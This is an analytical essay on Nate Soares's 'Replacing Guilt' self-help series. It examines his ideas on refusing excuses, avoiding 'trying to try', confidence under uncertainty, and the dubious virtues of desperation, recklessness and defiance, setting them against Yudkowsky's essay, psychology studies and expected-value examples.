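# Nate Soares on confidence, desperation and defiance in the Replacing Guilt essays

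## The series and the ideas these posts build on

*Replacing Guilt* is a series of essays on motivation that Nate Soares published on his personal blog, Minding Our Way, in 2015 and 2016. During those years Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and he later became its president. The essays are mostly about topics other than AI. They are self-help for readers who want to do something difficult without wearing themselves out, and Soares writes them as someone who regards the problems he works on as larger than he is.

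Soares, who posts on forums as So8res, published the opening post, *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015), on 19 April 2015. It describes two kinds of people who are motivated by guilt or shame. One binge-watches television, feels terrible about it, and turns that feeling into a burst of work the next day. The other feels guilty about stopping before they are exhausted, and so routinely works to exhaustion. Soares called guilt an unhealthy and inefficient source of motivation, and said he found it especially common in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He was drawing on people he knew and gave no figures.

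Guilt-based motivation here means working to avoid feeling like a bad person. Soares wanted to replace it entirely with an intrinsic drive, where you act because you care about the outcome and feel no obligation.

### The five arcs

Soares sorts the posts into five groups he calls arcs. A later forum edition, *Replacing Guilt* (So8res, 2022), lists 38 posts across the five arcs, plus two preliminary posts. His concluding post reviews each arc in turn.

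The first, "Fighting for something", deals with what he calls listless guilt, the vague feeling that there must be more to life than this. Soares thinks it affects people who have talked themselves into believing that nothing matters, and he argues that people can care about things outside and larger than themselves, whatever a nihilist says. Caring about such things turns the vague guilt into guilt about one particular thing left undone, which he has tools to address.

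The second arc, "Drop your obligations", asks readers to set aside everything they feel they "should" do and see where they would then put their effort.

The third, "Half monkey, half god", is about human limits. In one argument, Soares describes guilt as a threat that people make against themselves. A good threat rarely has to be carried out. Someone who threatens to break the legs of anyone who looks at them funny may end up fighting every day. Soares thinks a person who feels guilty every day has made the same mistake, because the guilt isn't deterring anything. He recommends studying one's failures with curiosity and experiment instead.

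In the fourth arc, "The dark world", Soares tries to draw motivation from how bad things are. The fifth, "Fire within", describes states of mind in which guilt seems alien. The main ones are "confidence all the way up", which means responding to doubt at each level of thinking with confidence at the level above, and the three "dubious virtues" of desperation, recklessness and defiance. Soares says each of these virtues can easily become a vice.

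Half of the 38 posts are in these last two arcs, after Soares has presented most of his tools against guilt. He explains why at the end of the third arc. Over a few months, three people had told him that he broke their motivation systems. One had become less able to care about what they were working on, another could no longer force themselves to work, and the third could no longer spur themselves on with guilt. Soares replied that he had partly intended this, since he thinks guilt can do harm in the long run, but that he had meant to replace guilt and so far had mainly removed it.

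He had also ruled out replacing guilt with a new goal that readers were "supposed to" pursue, because that would be one more obligation, and he had spent the second arc telling them to drop those. Instead, he promised a way of looking at the world, and left open whether cold resolve, hot desire or something else would motivate them.

Three complaints are weak evidence, but if they are accurate, the first half of the method can take away a motive that was working, even if it was unpleasant. That leaves open whether the second half supplies a new one. Soares's concluding post does not return to these three people.

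### The dark world

The fourth arc is the longest of the five in Gianluca Truda's audiobook of Soares's series *Replacing Guilt* (2021), at just over an hour and a half. Its central claim is that seeing a bad situation clearly can move a person to act, if they can bear to look at it.

The arc's first post, "Being unable to despair", takes up that proviso. Some people respond to a new difficulty by buckling down and others by despairing, and Soares says his next few posts assume the first response. He adds that the response depends on context, so someone who despairs over some problems probably buckles down over others. He warns that acknowledging everything stacked against you might cause you to buckle if you are not careful. He also doesn't think the size of the problem matters much, because feeling isolated or friendless has often brought him as much despair as the odds against anyone who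 wants to change the world.

Several posts in the arc are meant to make the view bearable. In one, Soares describes people as having a "grim-o-meter" and advises them to detach it from the state of the planet. Grimness helps people get through hard work immediately in front of them, but feeling it in proportion to the world's total misery is impractical and gets in the way of rest. In another post, he asks readers to choose "bad" over "worse" without suffering over the choice, and in a third, to give up excuses for failure, even good ones.

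Soares also tells readers to accept that they may lose. In *Come to your terms*, he writes, "Think the unthinkable. Consider that which is painful to consider." He wants them to work out exactly what is at stake, weigh the consequences, and come to terms with them.

An earlier post, on the word "should", helps explain why. Soares describes a person who cannot imagine failing. When they begin to fail, they panic and rush, their hands shake, and they keep repeating an action that is not working. They would have had a better chance if they had faced the possibility of failure beforehand. So, in his account, one reason to accept that you may lose is that it makes losing less likely. This is plausible for the timed, dexterous tasks he has in mind. It is less obvious for a project that lasts decades, but the advice seems sound there too, since the slow equivalent of panic may be a refusal to look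 at signs that the plan is going badly.

"Transmute guilt into resolve" describes the main mechanism. A friend had told Soares that he cared about humanity in the abstract but had trouble caring about most actual people, who seemed shallow and spiteful. The friend had once taught sixth grade, so Soares asked whether those people had been worth an effort when they were eleven. The friend said most of them had. Soares then asked how he felt about a world that turns such children into such adults. The friend reported some anger, some sense that he could do nothing about it, and some blaming of the victims, which he did not endorse. Soares took the last two for defenses, since a person who did not care would not need to assure himself that nothing could be done.

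He then applies this to walking past a beggar. The sight hurts, and people stop the hurt by pretending not to see, handing over some change, or thinking angrily about the voters they hold responsible. Some feel guilty, which Soares says "shorts out" the pain because guilt is easier to bear. Others think their money would do more good abroad. Soares grants that this standard EA argument may be true, but he thinks people can use even a true argument to numb the pain. He tells readers to notice the impulse to stop the pain, resist it, stay with the pain, and let it become resolve to change the conditions that produced it.

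Soares considers guilt a healthy reminder for someone who wants to help and is doing nothing. Once a person is already doing what they can, he thinks guilt stops being useful, and he would rather they felt anger at "a world where nobody is evil but everything is broken". He says the effort that follows should stay within what is healthy and sustainable.

Much of Soares's description of how people block the pain is recognizable, but the last step of his argument is weak. He gives little reason to expect that unblocked pain will turn into resolve rather than the despair he warned about at the start of the arc. He relies on his own experience and says so, calling this drive more robust and reliable than guilt "for me, at least".

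The closing post, "Dark, not colorless", is for readers who have looked at the dark world and despaired. Soares has watched friends lose hope this way and then slide from "I cannot fix this" to "nothing matters". He argues that their despair is evidence that something does matter. An empty universe would be dull to contemplate, and nobody would grieve over it. People despair of this one, where 150,000 people die each day, because it contains things worth saving and could be much better.

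This is a good argument against the slide into meaninglessness, but it doesn't address hopelessness as such. Something can be worth saving even if a given person can't save it, so someone who despairs because the odds are terrible can agree with the whole argument and still face the same odds.

### The law of equal and opposite advice

In "Being unable to despair", Soares tells readers who tend to despair that the coming posts might not help them. He also reminds everyone of the "law of equal and opposite advice": for any advice that some people need to hear, others need the reverse.

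The idea, though not the name, appears in an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?*, published the year before Soares began the series. It is unclear who coined the name. A later LessWrong post, *The problem with giving advice*, also refers back to Alexander. His essay continues an earlier discussion of "bravery debates", so the idea is somewhat older than 2014.

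Alexander starts from pairs of opposite advice, each right for some people. One person needs to hear that they are their own worst critic, and another needs to stop making excuses for themselves. He worries that people will hear the advice they don't need, because it is easier to join a group that celebrates your inclinations than one that fights them. Objectivism, Ayn Rand's philosophy of rational self-interest, might work as a support group where people who neglect their own needs learn to attend to them, and it helped a friend of his in this way. More often, he suspects, it attracts people who are already too selfish and lets them feel good about it, while those who could have used it are in charitable groups, encouraging each other to sacrifice even more.

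He therefore wonders whether people should automatically reverse any advice that tempts them, except feedback directed at them personally. He doubts that this would work literally, because some advice, such as not playing Russian roulette, is good for nearly everyone. He settles on checking whether roughly as many people need the opposite advice, and whether you chose to be in the audience for this advice, for instance by being a fan of the blog that offers it. If both are true, he thinks the opposite advice deserves at least as much consideration.

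Soares applies the law more gently. He asks readers to judge which kind of person they are and to skip what does not suit them. Alexander's argument gives some reason to doubt that they will judge well, since the people most drawn to essays about grim resolve may already have too much of it. The order of the series partly addresses this problem, because readers who start at the beginning go through a long run of posts on rest, limits and self-compassion before they reach the harsher ones.

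### "Trying to Try"

The fifth arc opens with two posts about the word "try". The idea behind them was already familiar on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning, from an October 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum and co-founded MIRI. *Trying to Try* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defends a line from *Star Wars* that he had once thought stupid, in which the Jedi master Yoda tells his pupil Luke to do or not do, because "there is no try".

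The obvious objection to Yoda's line is that nobody can simply decide to succeed. Yudkowsky agrees that no plan is certain to work, but he says that "I'm going to flip that switch" already means that the speaker will make the best plan they can and carry it out. He says that adding "try to" can change the goal from flipping the switch to merely having a plan that might flip it, and a person can have such a plan without doing much.

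The same holds for the more respectable aim to "maximize your probability of success". In principle, a planner with this aim should choose exactly the plan that someone set on success would choose, and Yudkowsky remarks that a machine able to revise its own planning ought to end up doing so. People tend not to, because this aim lets them decide what counts as maximizing. Someone who must have the outcome has to keep looking for better plans, including demanding ones, while someone who wants to have done their best with "available" resources can decide which resources are available and which rival plans to consider. They can count only what they already have on hand, and compare their plan with a worse one they invented.

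*Trying to Try* gives the example of a person who wants to try to make a million dollars and buys a lottery ticket. The odds are poor, but the person did try. They even tried their best, since they had only one dollar left after lunch. According to the essay, if the task required three times their life savings, they would either produce the money or fail, with no credit for effort.

Commenters found gaps in Yudkowsky's essay. Stuart Armstrong wrote that when he was younger he tried history and failed, and tried mathematics and succeeded. Putting everything into history would have been dumb. He argued that a superficial try is right when giving up is a reasonable option. Alan Crowe added that he often tries a plan he expects to fail because the failure will teach him something. Both points limit the essay to goals that a person must not give up, which is probably what Yudkowsky intended. An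 anonymous commenter objected that even with those goals, someone who asks only what needs to be done, and never what they can do, will end up gambling, possibly with their health. For readers already inclined to work until they drop, this is the most important objection.

Nick Tarleton objected that saying "I will do X" without being able to assign X a high probability felt to him like overconfidence, and like an outright lie if he then failed. Another commenter, Dagon, attributed this to an ambiguity, since "going to" can state an intention or make a prediction. Stating an intention isn't lying, but this distinction doesn't explain how a person can keep up the intention while believing the odds are unfavorable. Soares's posts on trying and on confidence address that difficulty.

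Soares does not name Yudkowsky in either of his posts on trying, and neither post appears in the long list of posts linking to *Trying to Try* on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. Yudkowsky's influence still seems fairly clear. Soares puts "trying to try" in quotation marks, as a phrase his readers would know, and contrasts it with "actually trying". He also uses Yoda's line as a title and discusses the scene in *The Matrix* where Morpheus tells Neo to stop trying to hit him and hit him. The first commenter under Yudkowsky's essay had quoted that scene in 2008.

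## Refusing excuses, dropping the word "try", and confidence under uncertainty

People who settle for having tried usually want an excuse afterwards, and "Have no excuses", a post from the fourth arc, is about those excuses. Soares opens it with a passage from C. Terry Warner's book *Bonds That Make Us Free* about tennis players who decide during a match that they are going to lose. From then on they throw themselves at the ball, dispute calls or fling the racket, and each of these prepares an explanation for the loss. Similarly, many of Soares's peers in high school and college had seemed to him to work hard at having a good cover story ready. He resolved never to excuse his own failures to himself, even when he had a very good excuse.

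### A license to fail

Soares calls an excuse "a license to fail" because having one ready makes failure more acceptable before it happens. The person is tempted to fall back on the excuse, and may spend effort keeping it good that could have gone into the task. Someone who refuses all excuses in advance makes failure harder to accept while they can still prevent it. Soares reports that he usually starts really trying to win at the moment he refuses them.

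Soares also argues that excuses get in the way of learning. An excuse blames the failure on something outside you, and if nothing you could have done would have changed the result, you have nothing to change next time. When people ask why you failed, he suggests saying only, "I'm sorry. I wasn't good enough." He says you can add that you know what went wrong and will do better, but only if that is true.

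The obvious difficulty with refusing excuses is bad luck. Soares imagines a bet that pays $1,000,000 nine times out of ten and costs $10,000 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.9 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $10,000, or $899,000, so nearly anyone who can afford to lose $10,000 should take it. One taker in ten will still lose. Soares pictures that person cursing the dice and making sure everyone present knows the bet was worth taking. He would prefer the loser to say that they made a bet, lost, and would make it again given what they knew then.

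Both versions of this person correctly think the bet was good, but the one who would bet again still takes responsibility for the decision and can find out that it was wrong. Suppose they lose five such bets in a row. If the odds of winning were really nine in ten, that would happen once in 100,000 times, so they probably misjudged the odds. A person who takes responsibility for each bet has to face this, while one who excuses each loss by blaming the dice has little reason to consider the five losses together.

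Soares's advice about owning a gamble is better than the less careful general rule he draws from it, that readers don't need to win every time but do need to learn every time. Someone who loses this bet once should learn almost nothing from it, since they already knew they might lose. If they insist on finding a lesson, they may learn to avoid good bets. They would also be wrong to say "I wasn't good enough."

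He treats illness much like the bet. Suppose a student becomes violently ill and misses a deadline. People know roughly how often they get sick, and they can know about the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks take. If the student left a lot of slack and still ran out of time, they took a reasonable gamble and lost. If they left none, Soares thinks they should say they messed up. This is strict, but it seems fair for anyone who regularly misses deadlines for a different reason each time.

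### The abusive relationship

The hardest case in the post is a person who leaves an abusive relationship after three years. Friends tell the person that their partner was gaslighting them, that they could not have done anything, and that they could not have known. Soares calls these excuses toxic because he thinks they take away the person's power to say that they could have known if they had been thinking more clearly, and that they can therefore learn not to be trapped again.

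The argument is weakest here. Gaslighting means manipulating someone until they doubt their own memory and judgment. If the partner did this, the friends are right about why it was hard to leave, and the person needs to understand that to recognize the same behavior earlier next time. Soares says people should understand their failures, and he would probably accept this as part of understanding one. But he also says flatly that "explanations are excuses", and the friends are attributing the difficulty to a cause outside the person, which he warns against.

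He also wrongly assumes that someone who couldn't have done better can't learn to do better. A person may have been unable to recognize the pattern the first time, but may recognize it easily the second because of what they went through in between. Soares lets the person who lost the bet judge their choice by what they knew when they made it, but he doesn't let the person who stayed do the same.

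An abusive partner, unlike dice, also decides to hurt someone. Soares never says that the victim is to blame for the abuse, but the mantra he takes from the post is to find the failure "in yourself, rather than in the world", and a person who follows it has no obvious way to say that somebody else did wrong.

The argument is partly right, because friends who insist that nothing could have been done may leave the person believing that nothing can be done next time either. Soares also warns against the opposite mistake, in which someone who has been betrayed decides never to trust anyone again. He thinks this looks like learning but is really just concluding that the world is bad, and he suggests learning to read people better instead.

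### Who should ignore the advice

Soares tells readers to consider ignoring "Have no excuses" if they run mainly on guilt or shame, tend to buckle under difficulty, or struggle with their sense of self-worth. Someone who has just escaped three years of abuse could easily belong to more than one of these groups, so the warning may apply to the person in his hardest example.

The warning also excludes the guilt-driven readers Soares wrote the series for. He could reply that the earlier arcs should have changed them by now, and his advice to refuse excuses is only for people who are done with guilt, comfortable with their limits, and able to keep their mood separate from the state of the world.

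This explains the warning, but Soares also describes refusing excuses as part of the toolset he uses to replace guilt. If it is safe only for people who have already stopped relying on guilt, it can't do much to replace it. It makes more sense as a way of staying demanding of oneself once guilt has gone.

### Experiments on self-handicapping

Psychologists have studied self-handicapping, which is close to what Soares saw among his peers. People who self-handicap create or choose an obstacle to their own performance so that they can blame it if they fail.

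Berglas and Jones (1978), in *Drug choice as a self-handicapping strategy in response to noncontingent success*, ran two closely related experiments with college students. In the first, some students worked on solvable problems and others on unsolvable ones, and the experimenters told all of them that they had succeeded. Students with solvable problems could believe they had earned this result, but to the others it looked like luck. Before a promised retest on similar problems, each student chose between a drug said to improve performance and one said to impair it.

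Only the men whose success seemed accidental preferred the drug that would hold them back. The women did not show the predicted effect. Men showed the same preference in the second experiment, but only when they had been told they had succeeded. Berglas and Jones presumed that these men expected to fail the retest and wanted an outside cause for the failure.

If that reading is right, some people will give up a better chance of success to have an excuse, which is the behavior Soares describes. But the effect appeared in only one sex, and after praise that the students had reason to think they didn't deserve. None of the students had resolved to refuse excuses, as Soares advises, so the experiments didn't test whether doing so would have changed anyone's choice.

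Later work is closer to his claim about learning. McCrea (2008), in *Self-Handicapping, Excuse Making, and Counterfactual Thinking*, reported five studies of thoughts about how a result could have been better. Earlier researchers had often found that such thoughts make people feel worse but more motivated to improve. McCrea found that they can also work as excuses. When the thoughts pointed to a self-handicap, they protected self-esteem after a failure, but they also reduced preparation for the next performance and made that performance worse.

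This supports the idea that an excuse makes people less likely to improve. It also complicates Soares's test for telling an excuse from real understanding. He contrasts blaming a bad knee or the sun with admitting that you didn't train hard enough. Yet "I would have won if I had trained" can also be an excellent excuse, because it doesn't call the speaker's talent into question. Since people can protect their self-image even while blaming themselves, whether they train harder afterwards matters more than what they blame.

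Excuses also benefit the people who make them. Thurmer, McCrea and Gollwitzer (2013) summarize earlier research as showing that self-handicapping protects self-esteem in the short term but harms performance and the motivation to improve in the long term. A person with low self-esteem may therefore lose needed protection by giving up excuses, which is a good reason to take Soares's warning seriously.

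There may be gentler ways to discourage excuses than banning them. *Replacing Guilt* emphasizes that you can learn to do better, and *Promoting a growth mindset decreases behavioral self-handicapping among students* describes an experiment on a similar idea, that ability can grow. Before a second intelligence test, participants chose music to listen to, on a seven-point scale from highly enhancing to highly detracting. Encouraging the belief that ability can grow reduced self-handicapping among students who leaned toward seeing it as fixed. This suggests that the hopeful part of Soares's advice might have some of the same effect without the ban on excuses, though the experiment didn't compare the two.

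### Doing instead of trying

Soares sees the word "try" as a possible excuse made in advance. Someone who says "I'm trying to solve this" can later say "well, I tried" and move on.

The first of his two posts on the word "try", "Stop trying to try and try", introduces the idea of putting success in the background. Soares compares someone sprinting up and down a soccer field to get as much exercise as possible with someone playing soccer. Both get exercise, but the sprinter has to keep deciding to go on, while the player is thinking about the game.

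"There is no try", posted a week later, turns this into an exercise in which you spend a few weeks without using "try" or its synonyms about yourself. Soares compares two people who are asked what they are doing. One says, "I'm trying to solve this math problem." The other says that they are following a promising line of inquiry, have two more to pursue if it leads nowhere, and will ask for help if all three fail. The first person can only succeed or fail next, so every pause is a chance to quit. If the second person's current approach fails, they move on to the next one.

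Soares asks for a finer description, in which each step is something you are definitely doing. Replacing "trying" with "working on" doesn't count, since he thinks it means the same thing. Nobody says they try to get dressed in the morning. A mathematician might say they are turning the problem into a program to see it from another angle, or making random algebraic changes and hoping one of them is the answer. They might also have to admit they are staring at the page until they can give up without losing face.

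That last description shows why the exercise can be useful. In an example from his own writing, Soares notices that he is "trying" to write an opening paragraph, looks closer, and finds that he is sitting in front of a screen waiting for his gut to tell him what to write. Describing it that way helps him see that he should make an outline on a whiteboard.

The finer description also helps with the complaint, made under Yudkowsky's essay, that "I will do X" is dishonest when X is unlikely. Soares agrees. Some self-help books recommend always saying that you are "doing" the thing, but he couldn't say with a straight face that he was winning a race while in tenth place. He can honestly say that he is following one line of inquiry and has two in reserve, because that doesn't predict the result.

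It is less clear that the word itself matters much. In the mathematics example, the second person also has a better plan. In a 2008 comment on *Trying to Try*, Stuart Armstrong suggested that Luke should have told Yoda he would try to lift his ship with the Force, then try a lever, then build a crane, and then look for another way off the planet. This answer has the same structure as the second mathematician's, but repeatedly uses the word "try". The exercise probably helps mainly by making people notice when they have no plan.

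Soares's method also has a risk that Yudkowsky's doesn't. Yudkowsky wants people to stay focused on the outcome, while Soares moves it into the background. A mathematician can honestly describe a month of small steps, complete every one, and get no closer to a proof. Soares's method reveals when someone is waiting for permission to quit, but it is less likely to reveal when someone is busy with the wrong things. That person still needs to check occasionally whether the steps are leading anywhere.

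### When a light attempt is enough

Others who commented on Yudkowsky's essay shared Armstrong's view that a superficial attempt is sometimes right. One commenter enjoyed working through Yudkowsky's posts but expected to be fired if they put in enough effort to understand all of them. Another replied that this was trying the optimal amount, not "trying your best". A later commenter described giving some problems a "light try". If they don't know how hard a problem is, and a solution is worth having only if it takes little effort, they think about it for a set number of minutes and drop it if they get nowhere. They really do want to solve it during those minutes.

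Yudkowsky's closing advice, to win or fail, leaves little room for working on a problem for a fixed time and then stopping, while Soares's advice leaves more. "I'm spending twenty minutes on this problem, and then I'm moving on" is a precise and honest description of what a person is doing. To an observer, it may look the same as staring at the page for twenty minutes until it is respectable to stop. Usually only the person doing it can tell whether they are working on the problem.

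The commenter with the "light try" also said they never fool themselves into thinking they have tried. When they don't want to do something, they catch themselves arguing that the problem is too hard to be worth starting. If this is accurate, dropping the word "try" would do little for them, because they make their excuse before they attempt anything.

### Confidence all the way up

The posts on trying explain how to describe an uncertain project honestly, and "Confidence all the way up" is about how to keep going with one. Soares begins that essay by saying that people told him he seemed confident, certain or arrogant, even though he was usually the first in a conversation to give probabilities and error bars.

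He once asked a friend about it, who suggested that Soares always seemed to have a solid grasp of the situation. Soares disagreed. In a recent conversation about how societies can break up monopolies, he had said exactly where he was unsure and where his models might be flawed. The friend replied that he had still sounded confident in his overall analysis. Soares disagreed again, saying that he had made up his probabilities, that he could have found better models if he could think better, and that he knew of many flaws in his thinking. He then realized that he was sounding confident even as he listed these doubts, and the friend agreed.

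From this he worked out a pattern. When he is unsure of a claim, he is confident in the analysis behind it. Where he doubts the analysis, he relies on his methods of reasoning. Where he doubts those, he relies on his friends and on failsafes, which he expects will eventually force him to notice an error and change his mind. If those fail too, he expects to "fail and die," reasoning badly beyond repair and not achieving his goals.

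Soares's confidence eventually runs out, and he ends with acceptance. He argues that nobody can do better, because honest reasoning never guarantees that everything will be fine, and anyone who waits for a guarantee before acting could wait indefinitely. People are already in motion, he says, and don't need to justify every belief before they take a step. This also answers a question left over from Yudkowsky's essay, which is how someone can keep an intention while thinking it will probably fail. In Soares's account, the intention never depended on thinking success was likely.

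Soares describes three ways of responding to a hard question, such as the one about monopolies. Some people are fairly sure they can't find the right answer, so they give none. Others make up bad answers and believe them wholeheartedly, which he thinks may be worse. He recommends coming up with several bad answers, working out why they are bad and where they stop applying, and using what you learn as best you can. This is good advice when a wrong first answer does little harm.

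Soares goes further when he says that the right response to uncertainty is never "to proceed at half speed". But slowing down for a week makes sense if a mistake would be permanent and a week of checking would probably reveal it. His advice to leave slack for illness already assumes something like this. He may just be making the more defensible claim that people shouldn't put only half their effort into whatever they have decided to do, including the checking.

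The levels of confidence may also protect him less than they seem to. Suppose his analysis, methods and friends would each miss one error in ten. If they missed errors independently, only one error in a thousand would get past all three. But he does the analysis, chooses the methods and picks the friends himself. If all three share a blind spot, nearly one error in ten could get through. Friends who disagree with him would be a better safeguard than friends who think as he does.

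As evidence, Soares offers his impression that eight of the ten most competent people he has met in person have some form of this mindset, and he says the ranking is his own estimate. He doesn't say how common the mindset is among the less competent people he has met. If it is equally common among them, the figure doesn't link it to competence. Competence could also produce the confidence, since people who are often right have reason to trust themselves. And a confident manner can make people look competent, which may have put some of the eight on his list. The figure is a reason to try the mindset for a while, as he suggests, but it is very weak evidence that the mindset works.

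The same manner can mislead listeners. Soares writes that the pattern reads as confidence "regardless of how much empirical uncertainty I'm under". If he sounds equally assured about a guess and about something he knows well, listeners can't tell from his tone which one they are hearing, though many will judge by it anyway. He was honest about his uncertainty with friends and family, giving them probabilities and listing the weak points in his models, but some of them evidently still heard certainty. Listeners would do better to ignore his tone and ask for the probability and what it is based on.

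## Desperation, recklessness and defiance

A person can accept all of Soares's advice about doubt and still put little effort into a project that will probably fail. His next three posts, on the dubious virtues of desperation, recklessness and defiance, are about putting in more effort. Soares warns that the law of equal and opposite advice applies to all three, but says he has found each crucial to a strong and healthy drive.

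### Desperation

Soares begins "Desperation" by distinguishing desperation towards people from desperation towards a goal. Letting people see that you are desperate for something from them can weaken your social position and strain the relationship. He says desperation towards a goal is vital for anyone who wants to work without guilt.

Part of the reason is probably that people react when they see that you need them. An employer who sees that an applicant will accept any salary can offer less, while a disease progresses at the same rate however badly a researcher wants to cure it. The two kinds of desperation are hard to separate, though, because the researcher also has to ask somebody for a grant.

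Soares wants readers to give themselves permission to go all out for something, at least in theory. A reader named Akash describes this as a thought experiment in *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, but warns that the summaries record what one person took from the series. You ask whether there is anything you would devote everything you had to protecting if it were threatened badly enough. If you can't think of anything, you ask why you are holding back. If you can, you ask whether anything you are working on now deserves the same treatment. Soares puts it mildly, asking only whether something is "worthy of a little desperation".

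The permission doesn't oblige anyone to do more. It helps people who always work at about half strength and can't tell whether their goals deserve no more effort or whether they would hold back from any goal. A parent who knows they would sell the house to pay for a child's operation knows they are capable of more, and may then decide that their current job doesn't merit it.

But people sell a house once, while most of the problems Soares has in mind last for decades, which is too long to treat as an emergency. Two of his earlier posts help here. In Akash's summary, "Working yourself ragged is not a virtue" treats effort as a downside and focuses on what a person can get done over the long run. "Half-assing it with everything you've got", one of the preliminary posts, is about putting your all into reaching a B-minus, if that is what you need. Someone following all three posts might be desperate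 to cure a disease, but still sleep eight hours a night and do the paperwork only as well as necessary.

People who desperately want to be good enough can also mistake that for desperation to reach a goal, since both feel urgent. One check is to imagine that a stranger solves the problem tomorrow. Someone who wanted the outcome would mostly feel relieved, so anyone who would mostly feel robbed has reason to suspect that guilt or pride is still driving them.

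### Recklessness

Soares rejects three kinds of recklessness before recommending a fourth. People who have trouble feeling or caring can be reckless in a way that destroys them. Friends trying to prove their commitment to each other can push the group into something dangerous that none of them would do alone. People who anger too quickly can do things they regret for the rest of their lives. Soares praises recklessness in pursuit of a goal outside oneself, which he has found to be rare.

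Soares spends much of the post answering people who worry about how changing themselves will affect them. They ask whether they will be able to do anything once their guilt is gone, whether they will break if they take in how bad the world is, and whether devotion to something larger will make them lose their connection to other people. "You are not made of glass," he tells them. He wants them to make the change and then fix whatever problems it causes.

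Soares imagines someone who gets rid of their guilt and is then mostly content to let the days slip by, though a small part of them still protests. He wants this person to make a desperate effort to find a new drive instead of going back to guilt. By the end of the third arc, people in a similar situation had told him that he broke their motivation systems. His advice to them would evidently be to keep going.

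Soares says people can recover from breaking a few parts of themselves if they are "modular rather than fragile". He tells readers in a fragile mental state to consider disregarding the whole post, but he doesn't explain how people could find out whether they are modular or fragile before something breaks. Readers who aren't sure could give up guilt about one thing, such as exercise, for a month and see what happens before giving up the rest of their guilt.

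### Two kinds of failing founder

As an undergraduate, Soares was president of an entrepreneurship club, and two kinds of would-be founder came to him for advice. The more common kind was excited about a half-formed idea that they thought would be the next Facebook. Soares expected these founders to fail in obvious ways, by writing code that nobody would buy, never finding their first users, or badly underestimating the technical difficulty.

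The next most common group was competent programmers with a decent idea, such as an app that gave couples a new way to communicate. They knew how naive the excited founders were, and they couldn't commit to their own ideas. They could make themselves work and tell themselves that they loved risk, but they didn't really expect to succeed. As a result, they never entered what Soares calls a fugue state, in which a founder works feverishly for fourteen hours a day and thinks about little else. He says that successful entrepreneurs report entering this state.

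Soares thinks the cautious founders were right that their odds were low but didn't need to let that weaken their effort. He sees no reason why the odds should determine how hard a person works once they have chosen a path. He would have the founders say "screw the odds" and work as hard as they can on the best path they can see until a better one appears. Ideally, they would match the excited founders' commitment while still watching for common mistakes.

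Philosophers have written about a similar attitude as hope. Philip Pettit's *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004) considers people who strongly want a life-extending drug and have an open mind about whether anyone will develop it before they reach their sixties. Pettit doesn't think this is hope in the substantive sense of pinning your hopes on something. For that, people must also set aside their doubts and act accordingly. Soares asks for something slightly different. His founder keeps the doubts in view but doesn't let them reduce the effort. This seems safer, if people can manage it, because a founder who stopped thinking about failure might also stop looking for the mistakes that cause it.

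The story about the club is weak evidence that they can manage it, or that it helps. Soares says both kinds of founder were doomed, but he doesn't report what became of any of them. Successful entrepreneurs may describe a fugue state, but many unsuccessful ones, especially the excited founders, could have been in one too. Some of the cautious programmers, who seemed to Soares unable to commit, may also have been right to hold back, because a decent idea for an app isn't necessarily worth fourteen hours a day to someone with other good options.

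There is also some tension between total commitment and readiness to switch. Soares points out that when the odds are low, a better path is likely to appear sooner, presumably because a poor path is easy to improve on. But someone who spends every waking hour on one plan probably isn't looking for a better one, and so won't notice it. Soares also wants people to be able to change their entire life "at the drop of a pin", but someone who did this for every slightly better option would never finish anything that takes years. People could avoid both problems by choosing a date in advance to compare their options, and working without second thoughts until then.

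### When the odds should decide

Soares is right that low odds don't have to reduce effort, but people still need the odds to choose what to work on. Suppose Path A offers a 5% chance of a result worth 100, and Path B offers a 20% chance of a result worth 20. Their expected values are 5 and 4, so A is slightly better despite its lower odds. If someone picks A, becomes discouraged and works at half effort, their chance of success might fall to 2%. A would then be worth only 2, and they would have done better on B. This is the cautious founders' mistake, and the remedy is to choose A and work on it at full effort.

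Now suppose that working flat out on A also brings a 30% chance of damage, such as lost savings or a ruined marriage, with a value of −10. That lowers A's expected value by 3, to 2, so B is the better choice.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Path A, full effort | 5% × 100 | 5 |
| Path A, half effort | 2% × 100 | 2 |
| Path B, full effort | 20% × 20 | 4 |
| Path A, full effort, with damage costing 10 | 5 − (30% × 10) | 2 |
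| Path A, full effort, with damage that costs 2 to repair | 5 − (30% × 2) | 4.4 |

In the last row, the damage is easy to repair and A is the better choice again. Soares's advice suits this case. He addresses readers who know what they need to do next but worry that it will break something else important. He tells them to do it, try not to break anything vital, and if they do, "fix it and keep moving".

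This may be good advice about a job or a daily routine, but some vital things can't be fixed. The risk of permanent harm also grows with repetition. If each new venture carried an independent 30% chance of such harm, someone who tried five would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of suffering it at least once. The damage may also fall on a spouse or an employee who never agreed to the risk.

Caution has drawbacks too, and Soares wrote the post partly because he thinks too many people are stagnant. Akash takes "Being unable to despair" to mean that doing nothing is one possible response to weigh against the others. A cautious founder making that comparison might find the safe job worth less than either path, but would still have to consider the harm each path could do.

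### Defiance

Soares used to tell people that he was roughly 90% fueled by defiance. People usually joked that reverse psychology must work on him, so he stopped saying it until he could explain what he meant.

Most people Soares talks to think of defiance as a stance against an authority figure. They might imagine a child who is told to finish broccoli they hate, and who eats it as petulantly as possible while plotting revenge. Soares thinks this child has the virtue, but he finds it in the moment before the petulant eating, when the child steels themselves and refuses to let anyone order them around. A more patient child might see that open rebellion would bring harsh consequences and get even later, but neither child wonders whether to give in. Soares wants people to have the same reflex about whatever is wrong with the world, so that they only have to decide how to fight it.

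Soares suggests that defiance is usually healthy towards states of the world and usually unhealthy towards people. He recommends defying death, for example, but thinks that when people give you orders in a stern voice, you can ignore or obey them, depending on the social context. He allows defiance towards them when you really need to show that you aren't beholden to them and gentler reminders have failed.

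The joke about reverse psychology suggests one reason for this rule. Anyone who knows that you will do the opposite of what they say can steer you by giving orders, but nobody can use this trick if what you defy is death. The rule offers only partial protection, because a campaigner can still manipulate you by choosing which wrongs to show you.

Soares's rule is also harder to follow when particular people keep a bad situation going. Tenants whose landlord won't repair the heating may have to defy the landlord, which his exception probably allows. The rule can still help them focus on getting a warm apartment rather than on humiliating the landlord.

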